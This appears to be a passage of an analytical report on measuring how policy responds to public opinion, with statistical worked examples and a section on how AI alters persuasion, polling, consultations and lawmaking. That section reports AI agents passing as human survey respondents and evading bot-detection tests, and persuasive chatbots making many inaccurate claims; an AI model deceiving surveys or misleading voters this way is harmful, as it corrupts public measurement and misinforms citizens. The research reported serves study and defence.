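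A less extreme extrapolation has the same problem. These three invented governments respond identically to small shifts in opinion:

| Shift in opinion | 2 points | 4 points | 10 points | 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds in proportion | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Accepts only small changes | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Gives way to strong pressure | 1 | 2 | 8 | 40 |

If opinion has never moved by more than 4 points, researchers will estimate a slope of 0.5 in all three countries. The standard error won't show whether the slope changes when opinion moves further, because it measures uncertainty about the slope within the observed range and is calculated on the assumption that the line stays straight outside it.

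One response is to ask about a counterfactual preference change, meaning a change in what people want that a researcher imagines or induces. An example is asking what Congress would do if support for abolishing Social Security rose by 40 points overnight. There are good reasons to prefer historical shifts to arbitrary ones like this. Historical shifts have causes, such as a recession or a new generation of voters, and officials, parties and lobbies had to deal with them. A public that suddenly wanted to abolish Social Security would differ from the present one in many other ways, and officials might reasonably suspect that the poll was wrong. Nobody has evidence about how a government would behave in that situation, so any answer mostly reflects the assumptions of whoever gives it.

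But studying only historical shifts can miss the cases that matter most. A government might follow the public on whether to spend 3 percent more on schools but refuse to break up the largest companies if the public wanted it to. That government would look responsive in the historical record if the public had never asked for the breakup. News coverage may help explain why opinion has stayed within its usual range, since Page and Shapiro tentatively suggest that American news favours capitalism and the status quo. If people with power over policy also help to keep opinion within limits they can accept, researchers never observe the shifts those people would resist.

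Rare historical shifts of 20 points or more are a reasonable compromise because they actually happened and are large enough to test whether the relationship stays linear.

### How often policy moved with opinion

Page and Shapiro's 1983 study contains some of these larger shifts. According to AAPOR (2013), the American Association for Public Opinion Research, they found that policy moved in the same direction as opinion within a year in 66 percent of well over 200 cases. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 50 percent. Suppose policy follows opinion in a share *q* of cases and otherwise moves at random. Then:

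$$q + \frac{1 - q}{2} = 0.66$$

This gives a *q* of 0.32, so an agreement rate of two-thirds could mean that policy really followed opinion in only about a third of cases.

Policy agreed with public opinion more often after larger changes in opinion, after stable ones and on prominent issues. Officials may pay more attention to large changes, but there are at least two other possible reasons why agreement was more common after them. Some apparent changes of 6 or 7 points are partly sampling error, which policy can't follow, so agreement would be lower for small changes even if officials treated all real changes alike. Large changes also tend to build up over many years, which gives policy more time to adjust. Without separating size from duration, we can't say how a government would respond to a large change that happened quickly.

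Page and Shapiro took the sequence of events to suggest that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against concluding that responsiveness pervades American politics.

Officials may also respond to the size of the majority rather than the size of the change. A 15-point rise in support creates a majority if it starts at 40 percent but only enlarges one if it starts at 70 percent. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018), which covers seven health and immigration issues in the American states, reports that states were more likely to bring policy into line with opinion when the majority was large. AAPOR describes a similar result for Ronald Reagan's administration, whose policies agreed with majority opinion 54 percent of the time overall and nearly 75 percent of the time on prominent domestic issues with large majorities. If officials do respond to the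 size of the majority, a slope that assigns the same effect to every point of support will be wrong even for moderate shifts.

### Same-sex marriage in the United States

The shift in American opinion on same-sex marriage is one of the largest and most lasting that pollsters have recorded. Gallup has asked since 1996 whether the law should recognise these marriages as valid.

| Year | Support | What governments, courts and voters did |
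|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | Congress denied federal recognition in the Defense of Marriage Act |
| 2004 | 42% | Marriages began in Massachusetts after a 2003 ruling by its highest court; voters in eleven states approved bans in November |
| 2009 | 40% | Vermont's legislature became the first to legalise same-sex marriage without a court order, months after California's voters had banned it |
| 2011 | 53% | New York's legislature legalised it |
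| 2012 | 50% | Voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington approved it |
| 2013 | 53% | The Supreme Court struck down the central part of the 1996 act |
| 2015 | 60% | The Supreme Court required every state to allow it |
| 2022 | 71% | Congress wrote recognition into federal law |
| 2025 | 68% | |

From 1996 to 2009, support for same-sex marriage rose by 13 points, but most new laws restricted it. By the end of 2008, about thirty states had written bans into their constitutions. A researcher who fitted a line to those years might have found that rising support led to more restrictive policy. Support then rose by another 20 points in six years and the policy reversed completely, which the earlier trend would have predicted very poorly.

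The pattern makes more sense if majority support matters. Most Americans still opposed same-sex marriage when states were banning it, and most states that approved it by legislation or popular vote did so around or after the time national support reached 50 percent.

The Massachusetts court is an exception, since it ruled when national support was well below half. Such rulings may have helped change opinion by making married same-sex couples a familiar sight. Barack Obama's endorsement can't explain the first national majority, because it came a year later, in May 2012. But campaigners tried to persuade judges, legislators and the public at the same time, so the order of events doesn't prove that opinion caused the later rulings. More generally, AAPOR notes that researchers agree the Supreme Court's decisions are largely in line with public preferences, but disagree on whether the Court follows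 the public or leads it.

After the public got the policy, support rose from 60 percent in 2015 to 71 percent in 2022, whereas a simple thermostatic model predicts a fall. Coggins and colleagues call this kind of movement absolute opinion change. The question's wording also matters, because Gallup asks what the law should be, not whether people want more than they have. The change is less secure among Republicans, whose support fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025.

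AAPOR cites research by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues which found that public support for the death penalty fell after DNA tests and other evidence showed that many people on death row were innocent, and that death sentences and executions then fell too. This response was gradual and did not require a new majority. But the evidence may have caused both declines directly, since it could have made jurors and prosecutors more cautious regardless of public opinion.

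### How soon a decline would show

Suppose that responsiveness fell by half. To detect this, researchers would have to compare an old estimate with a new one, and both have errors. Wlezien's defence coefficient is 2.70, ignoring the minus sign, with a standard error of 0.41. If another 15 years of data gave 1.35 with the same error, the difference would be 1.35 and its standard error would be:

$$\sqrt{0.41^2 + 0.41^2} = 0.58$$

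The difference is 2.3 standard errors, just above the usual detection threshold of two. For social spending, the coefficient is 0.18, with a standard error of 0.04. If that coefficient halved, the difference would be 0.09, with a standard error of 0.057. That is 1.6 standard errors, which researchers couldn't distinguish from chance.

These coefficients measure how the public reacts to policy. They could fall because people were paying less attention to budgets, even if government was as responsive to public opinion as before.

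One measure of how policy responds to public opinion is Gilens and Page's coefficient of 0.64, which relates average citizens' support for a proposal to its adoption when no other group is in the regression. The regression's *R²* of 0.031 across 1,779 proposals implies a standard error of about 0.085 for the coefficient. If another 22 years of proposals gave an equally precise estimate of 0.32, the difference between the two would be 2.7 times its own standard error.

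More generally, let *b* be the old estimate, *s* its standard error and *T* the number of years behind it. If each new year is as informative as each old one, *n* new years give a standard error of *s*√(*T*/*n*). A halving reaches two standard errors when:

$$\frac{b}{2} = 2\sqrt{s^2 + s^2\frac{T}{n}} \quad\text{or}\quad n = \frac{T}{\left(\frac{b}{4s}\right)^2 - 1}$$

| Estimate | *b* | *s* | *T* | New years needed |
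|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public's reaction to defence budgets | 2.70 | 0.41 | 15 | 9 |
| Public's reaction to social budgets | 0.18 | 0.04 | 15 | 56 |
| Policy's link to average citizens' support, alone | 0.64 | 0.085 | 22 | 9, plus 4 to observe outcomes |
| The same, with the affluent and interest groups included | 0.03 | 0.08 | 22 | No number is enough |

The formula has no solution unless the old estimate is more than four times its standard error. The estimate in the last row is far below that threshold. If Gilens and Page are right that average citizens have almost no independent influence, their measure can't show that influence declining. The estimate of 0.64 avoids this problem only because it includes coincidental representation, so it could stay high even if average citizens lost whatever influence they had, as long as policy still followed the preferences of the affluent.

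Two standard errors is also a lenient threshold. If a real halving has an expected difference of exactly two standard errors, it will go undetected about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it requires an expected difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which raises the 9 years in the third row to 27, plus the 4 years for outcomes.

Changes are even harder to detect in quiet periods, because a slope can be estimated precisely only if the explanatory variable varies. Without the large increases of 1981 and 1982, Wlezien's defence estimate is 2.46 and its standard error rises from 0.41 to 0.67. The estimate is then less than four times its standard error, so no amount of new data would reveal a halving. The nine-year figure in the first row therefore depends on including those two unusual budgets.

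Alan Monroe's studies show an apparent decline of about the size researchers might hope to detect. AAPOR reports that policy agreed with majority opinion in 64 percent of more than 200 cases in his first study, 55 percent in the early 1990s and 53 percent by the end of that decade. With 200 cases in each period, the drop from 64 to 55 percent would be 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, which would take about 236 cases in each period to reach. Even a clear drop would be hard to interpret, because Monroe measured congruence, which also falls if status quo bias gets worse.

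A gradual loss would take longer to detect than a sudden one. Suppose the coefficient of 0.64 fell in a straight line to zero over 20 years. The average would stay high at first because early proposals would still show nearly the old relationship. It would differ from the old estimate by two standard errors only after about 17 years of proposals, and the outcomes of the last ones would take another four years to observe, by which time the relationship would have been gone for a year. Surveying opinion on three times as many proposals each year would save only about three years, because much of the remaining error is in the old estimate and the public of 1981 can't be surveyed again.

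## What AI changes in the link between citizens and policy

Comparing an old estimate of responsiveness with a new one assumes that polls, officials and laws work much the same way in both periods. AI is changing all three. People discuss politics with chatbots, AI agents answer surveys, officials use AI to sort what the public sends them, and legislators have used it to draft laws. Any of these can change citizens' actual influence, or only the estimate of it.

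### Forming opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models argued for set positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. In the average condition, a chat of about nine minutes raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after chats with one model, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

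The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model using every method they tested would shift agreement by 15.9 points, but about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims.

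Hause Lin and colleagues ran experiments around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that chats with a model that favoured one American candidate raised support for that candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, and that about a third of the effect lasted a month. The effects were larger on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where they reached double digits. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, which may not be true of voters outside the experiments.

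Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, measured changes in the share of people who support or oppose a policy. This is closer to what responsiveness studies use than average agreement is, since a 10-point rise in average agreement does not mean that ten more people in a hundred support a policy. Chatbots arguing against a $15 minimum wage raised the share of Americans opposed to it by 13.6 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for a campaign advertisement, as estimated from an earlier experiment. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, the figures were 20.3 points for chatbots and 13.5 for a video.

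AI also persuades better than skilled people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters who helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted agreement by 8.3 points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. After coaching, debaters could match an AI only when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did.

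How far any of this moves a whole country depends on how many people have such conversations and whether they all push the same way:

$$\text{national shift} = \text{share who chat} \times \text{effect} \times \text{share of effect left} \times \text{imbalance}$$

If a tenth of voters have a chat that moves their opinion by 13.6 points, all in the same direction, and 40 percent of the effect lasts, national opinion moves by 0.1 × 13.6 × 0.4, or about half a point. If 60 percent of voters have such a chat, it moves by 3.3 points, as much as policy mood often moves during a presidency. But if 60 percent of those chats favour one side and 40 percent the other, the imbalance (the first share minus the second) is 20 percent, and opinion moves by only 0.65 points. Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention, and it's unclear how many people would choose a long political argument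 with a chatbot.

AI could also weaken Erikson's argument that errors cancel out across a large public. If 1,000 people each misjudge something by 20 points in random directions, their average is typically off by about 0.6 points. If they all ask the same model and its answers push each person's estimate a further 3 points in the same direction, the average is off by about 3, and surveying more people won't reduce that error.

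### Measuring opinions

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answers online surveys as an invented person and remembers its earlier answers. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the agent evaded detection in 99.8 percent of 6,000 attempts. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that as few as 10 to 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have reversed the predicted outcome in seven national polls before the 2024 election.

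That result partly reflects how close the polls were. In a poll of 1,500 people, adding 52 fake supporters would raise a candidate from 48 to 49.7 percent. This could decide who appears to be winning, but researchers who relate opinion to policy would hardly notice it. They need to know what share of all answers is fake.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than joining a survey company's panel, building a believable history and staying undetected. Two of the five researchers have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. The objection is still reasonable, because Westwood showed what an agent could do but did not show how many were doing it.

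Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to count the AI agents answering online surveys. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did. Only 2.4 percent of the people tested in person failed any of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent at Prolific to 41 percent at the platform that drew on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in answers from elsewhere. A study funded by Prolific and described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth.

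The tests never caught an agent whose designer knew all of them in advance, but it cost $6.23 per survey, and participants earned only $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody would use it to make money. The loss might not deter people with political aims, who could produce 52 such responses for about $324 if they could get the accounts.

Fake accounts are hardest to get on panels that choose their own members. Pew Research Center explains that someone with five fake accounts on open platforms could in theory earn $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's panel can't open several accounts, and they take fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each. Polls that use randomly sampled panels like Pew's are therefore much safer for measuring responsiveness than polls that anyone can join.

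Some organisations survey a language model instead of people, asking it to answer as, say, a woman in her thirties with a college degree. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that the simulated answers came within about 2 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. An error of 12.8 points would be larger than most of the opinion changes that Page and Shapiro found in half a century of polls. The paper's publisher sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result.

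A simulated sample can also match the survey totals while its individual respondents are unrealistic. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for the closest simulated match to each real respondent in two American surveys. On their measure, a score of 1 means that simulated people resemble real ones as closely as a second sample of real people would, and higher scores are worse. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. A crude method that drew each answer separately from the real totals, ignoring whether a person's answers fit together, scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other. Some models produced too many typical people, and others produced combinations of answers unlike those of real respondents.

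This would be a serious problem for any study of whose opinions count. A simulated public can easily leave out people who want both higher taxes and tighter limits on abortion, and the income groups in Gilens's data differ on those issues.

### Reaching officials

Officials also learn about opinion from letters, petitions and consultations. In a field experiment published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 letters to about 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, now a very old model, wrote the rest. Legislators answered the AI letters only about 2 percentage points less often, so even then many offices either couldn't tell the difference or didn't mind.

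AI can increase the number of genuine messages too. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Chatting with an AI that encouraged them to sign made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so in one study and 19.7 points in another. The versions of the AI that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was mostly among people who already agreed.

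Petitions can therefore grow without any change in opinion. Suppose 400 of a district's 1,000 voters support a proposal, and 10 percent of supporters normally sign a petition for it. The legislator receives 40 signatures. If an AI campaign raises the signing rate to 30 percent, the legislator receives 120. Support is still 40 percent, but a legislator who judges it by signatures would think it had tripled. This could make the legislator's view of public opinion more or less accurate, depending on which side was underrepresented before.

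AI can give officials the wrong idea of a person's opinion without changing the opinion itself. *Who's in Charge?* gives the hypothetical example of someone who wants to save a forest but has no time to write, so an AI assistant drafts a public comment that misstates the person's position.

Officials have begun to use AI to read such comments. In May 2025, the British government announced that an AI tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures into themes, with results almost identical to those of human officials. How the software treats duplicates can greatly change the apparent level of support for a proposal. A consultation might receive 1,500 identical letters in favour and 500 individual letters, 400 of them against. If each letter counts, 80 percent are in favour. If the identical letters count as one, about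 20 percent are. Officials have always had to make this choice, but now they may make it once, in a software setting, for every consultation they run.

### Drafting and deciding

In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, approved an ordinance on stolen water meters that a councillor had asked ChatGPT to write. The Associated Press reported that he told his colleagues only afterwards. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to write new laws and propose changes to existing ones. That July, The Washington Post described a tool that the Trump administration had used to review more than 1,000 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks and decide which ones to drop.

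A councillor chose the purpose of the Brazilian ordinance, and other councillors voted on it, so AI replaced only the drafting. In the American case, officials used the tool to help decide which rules to keep. That affects citizens' influence more directly, because officials who review a thousand recommendations in two weeks can't weigh each one.

Responsiveness studies could easily miss such a change. Suppose the public wants a $14 minimum wage and Congress passes one, but an AI system drafts exemptions that leave out 30 percent of low-paid workers. Gilens's method would count the proposal as adopted with or without the exemptions. Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson argued that the public can guide only the general direction of policy. If so, AI could write many such details without lowering their estimate of responsiveness, even when the details together greatly change what the law does.

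### When a state needs its citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues worry more broadly that officials could lose their reasons to follow the public. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but also because governments need people to pay taxes, fill offices, and staff the army and police. Soldiers can refuse orders, and officials can use their judgement when a rule would be cruel. In this account, states expanded schooling and the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

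If AI did most of this work, a state could neglect its citizens with fewer consequences. It would still collect taxes, but from AI companies' profits. Police forces that relied on AI could prevent protests using far fewer officers, and laws might become too complicated for citizens to use without AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to continue in the milder version of this future, with politicians increasingly asking AI systems which laws to pass and even what the existing law is. They compare such states with "rentier states", whose governments can fund themselves from oil and so depend less on taxpayers.

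The comparison with oil is open to dispute. Many oil-rich countries are autocracies, but they also differ from democracies in other ways, so oil may not be the cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over time in a 2011 study and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies, and that including earlier decades obscures it. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the income. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may protect citizens even when the state has income besides taxes.

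Retired people are another difficulty for the argument. Most of them no longer work and many pay little tax on their income, yet governments protect their pensions, largely because they vote and have organisations such as AARP. This suggests that votes can be enough. But no democracy has yet had to rely on votes alone. Retired people live among relatives who work, and the police and officials they deal with are human.

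The argument also depends on revenue leading to influence. A government that depends on taxes from a few AI companies might listen mainly to those companies. Average citizens would then lose influence to business rather than to AI systems. Gilens and Page's regression is designed to separate the influence of average citizens from that of business. The two groups' preferences are almost unrelated in the data, so collinearity would not be the main obstacle.

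Researchers could test part of this now. American states differ in how much they depend on taxing residents, and Alaska, which has no state income tax, has long funded its government largely from oil. Caughey and Warshaw's method could show whether policy follows opinion less closely when a state's oil income rises. The result would be imprecise because few states have had large changes in oil income. The test also couldn't show what happens when a government needs fewer civil servants or police officers, since oil doesn't replace them.

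### How AI could make government more responsive

Much of the evidence on how governments miss public opinion concerns problems that AI could reduce. Politicians misjudge their voters' views by large margins, and the letters they receive come from an unrepresentative minority. In the earlier example, politicians who noticed only half of a 10-point rise in support became 4 points more likely to vote yes. If better summaries of polls and letters let them notice 90 percent of the rise, they would become 7.2 points more likely to vote yes, so the public's influence would nearly double without any change in politicians' motives.

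Making information available may not be enough, since hardly any of the legislators in Kalla and Porter's study visited a website showing their constituents' opinions. But an AI assistant could put the same figures into the briefing a legislator reads before a vote, which is closer to what worked in New Mexico.

AI could also help people who seldom take part in politics. Someone who can't write a formal letter, or doesn't know which office is responsible, can now get help with both in minutes. Citizens also need to know what politicians stand for. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* (Villaplana and Malý, 2026) describes free software that gathers comparable information on primary candidates, whom voters can't tell apart by party label. If voters used such tools to judge what officials had done, politicians would have more reason to anticipate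 the next election.

Some voters already support parties built around this idea. In Japan, a candidacy known as AI Anno came fifth of 56 in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo. *Synthetic political actors* reports that the project grew into a national party, Team Mirai, which won one seat in the upper house in 2025 and 11 in the House of Representatives in 2026, with 3.8 million votes for its party list. By contrast, a British candidate called AI Steve, who promised policies developed with voters through AI, received 179 votes. Team Mirai's success shows demand for more responsive politics. To see whether the party delivers it, researchers would have to compare its legislators' votes with what its supporters want.

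A more ambitious proposal is for AI representatives to vote on people's behalf. *Generative AI voting* simulates this with data from three American presidential elections and a city budget vote, and reports that fair methods of combining votes can withstand many of the models' biases and inconsistencies. The collective choice can therefore be right even when many representatives get their voters wrong, though this is less likely if the errors all go in the same direction. Kumagae and Kaneko's results also suggest that a representative given only a person's age, income and education may vote like a typical member of that group. A representative that asks the person would have a better chance of voting as they would.

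Relying less on human officials could increase responsiveness too. A legislature may fail to act on a popular idea because nobody has time to draft the bill, and an agency may leave thousands of comments unread. If AI does this drafting and reading, more of what the public wants could become policy. AI would also help well-funded groups produce more bills and comments, so the gain for ordinary citizens depends on who gets the tools and how officials use them.

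### When the estimate rises and influence falls

A higher estimate would be good news if it came from better information, but the estimate can also rise while people lose influence. In this invented example, public support for spending used to rise or fall by 4 points for people's own reasons, such as long hospital waits, and spending then rose or fell by $2 billion. The slope *b* was 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

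Later, both the public and the budget office take advice from the same AI system. The advice moves public support by 3 points and spending by $5 billion, in whichever direction the system advises. People's own reasons still move their opinions by 4 points, but now change spending by only $0.4 billion.

| Opinion change from people's own reasons | Opinion change from AI advice | Total change in opinion | Change in spending ($ billion) |
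|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +3 | +7 | +5.4 |
| +4 | −3 | +1 | −4.6 |
| −4 | +3 | −1 | +4.6 |
| −4 | −3 | −7 | −5.4 |

If all four cases are equally common, regressing spending on total opinion gives a slope of 0.66, and a researcher would report that responsiveness had increased by a third. But when the advice stays the same, an 8-point change in people's own views changes spending by only $0.8 billion, so their influence has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1.

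This is the familiar problem of a common cause, which human leaders can also create. AI could make it more widespread, even if nobody intends it, because one system can advise millions of citizens and many agencies on every issue at once.

People in this example might be content, because policy often moves in the direction they say they want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a public can lose control while getting what it asks for, if something else increasingly decides what it asks for. But taking advice doesn't always mean losing control. Someone who learns from an AI system that a programme is failing, checks the evidence and changes their mind has formed their own preference. The table's first two columns are therefore much easier to separate in an invented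 example than in a survey.

### When the estimate falls and influence doesn't

Fake survey answers can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose real support for spending is 48 percent in some years and 56 percent in others, and that spending is $4 billion higher in the second kind of year. Influence is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, or $0.5 billion per percentage point, and it stays there because officials learn what people want from elections and from talking to them. But 10 percent of the answers in the polls researchers use are now fake. The people behind the fakes make 90 percent of them favour spending in some years and only 10 percent in others.

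| Real support | Fake answers in favour | Support in the poll | Extra spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 10% | 44.2% | 0 |
| 48% | 90% | 52.2% | 0 |
| 56% | 10% | 51.4% | 4 |
| 56% | 90% | 59.4% | 4 |

The slope calculated from the polls is 0.25, half the true value. Fake responses distort it this much because they raise or lower the poll results by about 4 points from year to year, and real opinion moves only about as much.

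The same 10 percent of fake answers would distort the estimate less in a study like Gilens's, where support ranges from very low to nearly unanimous. If the fake answers were always evenly split, the poll would show 48.2 and 55.4 percent, a difference of 7.2 points instead of 8, and the slope would rise slightly, to 0.56. Researchers therefore can't correct for fakes by assuming they always lower the estimate.

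If officials also rely on the contaminated polls, citizens do lose influence. Suppose spending rises by $0.5 billion for each point of support in the poll. A swing in fake answers from 10 to 90 percent in favour raises the poll by 8 points and spending by $4 billion, while a rise in real support from 48 to 56 percent raises them by 7.2 points and $3.6 billion. Whoever controls the fake answers has slightly more influence than the whole public, but a regression of spending on these polls still gives a coefficient of exactly 0.5.

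### Measurements that would tell these cases apart

Comparing online panels with verified samples would help to reveal fake respondents. A polling organisation would recruit people at random, confirm in person or by post that they exist, and ask them the same questions as an online panel at the same time. In the first row of the second table, the verified sample would show about 48 percent and the online panel 44.2. With 1,000 people in each, that gap could be chance, so each would need about 4,000 to bring the gap's margin of error down to 2.2 points. The results might also differ because different kinds of people agree to take part. Running both for several years would help to separate this effect from that of fakes, because it should be fairly steady, while the effect of fakes may jump from one year or question to the next.

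Verifying that the people in a sample are human can't show whether they took their opinions from AI. To detect that, researchers need to know what AI systems advised. An agency could record each recommendation its system made, along with what the public wanted before the proposal became news. The informative cases are those where the two disagree, as in the middle rows of the first table, where spending follows the AI's advice against people's own views.

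Citizens and agencies that consult similar AI systems will mostly agree, so disagreements between citizens and an agency's AI system may be rare, as disagreements between income groups were in Gilens's data. Suppose citizens used to prevail in half of all disagreements and now prevail in 30 percent. Researchers would need about 90 disagreements from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Because status quo bias favors whichever side opposes change, they would also have to count the cases where citizens wanted change separately from those where the AI system did.

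Researchers can test an agency's AI system in a way they can't test legislators, by giving it the same case twice and changing only the reported level of public support. Suppose the system recommends adopting 45 percent of 200 past proposals when reported support is 30 percent, and 65 percent of them when reported support is 70 percent. The slope is (65 − 45) ÷ (70 − 30) = 0.5. If officials accept four-fifths of the recommendations and ignore opinion in the remaining cases, reported opinion affects decisions through the system with a slope of about 0.4. An agency could repeat the test whenever it changed its software and notice within days if the slope had fallen, whereas the estimates discussed earlier need decades.

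As in New Mexico, this measures the response to reports about opinion, so it also needs evidence that the reports are accurate. It also assumes that officials would accept recommendations equally often whatever the public wanted. To check this, researchers could give officials a case with verified polling, randomly assign whether they also see the system's recommendation, and compare how closely each group's decisions follow the public. If officials who see the recommendation follow the public less, AI is reducing the public's influence at that step, and if they follow it more, the optimistic view is right about that agency.

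Finally, researchers need changes in opinion that didn't come from the same advice. The persuasion experiments offer one way to create them. If the independent campaign described earlier moved opinion by 15 points instead of 5, it would need about 270 legislators in each group instead of 2,450. An AI chat can have an effect that large on the people who take part. But if only a tenth of a district's voters took part, district opinion would move by 1.5 points, and the experiment would need more legislators than the United States has.
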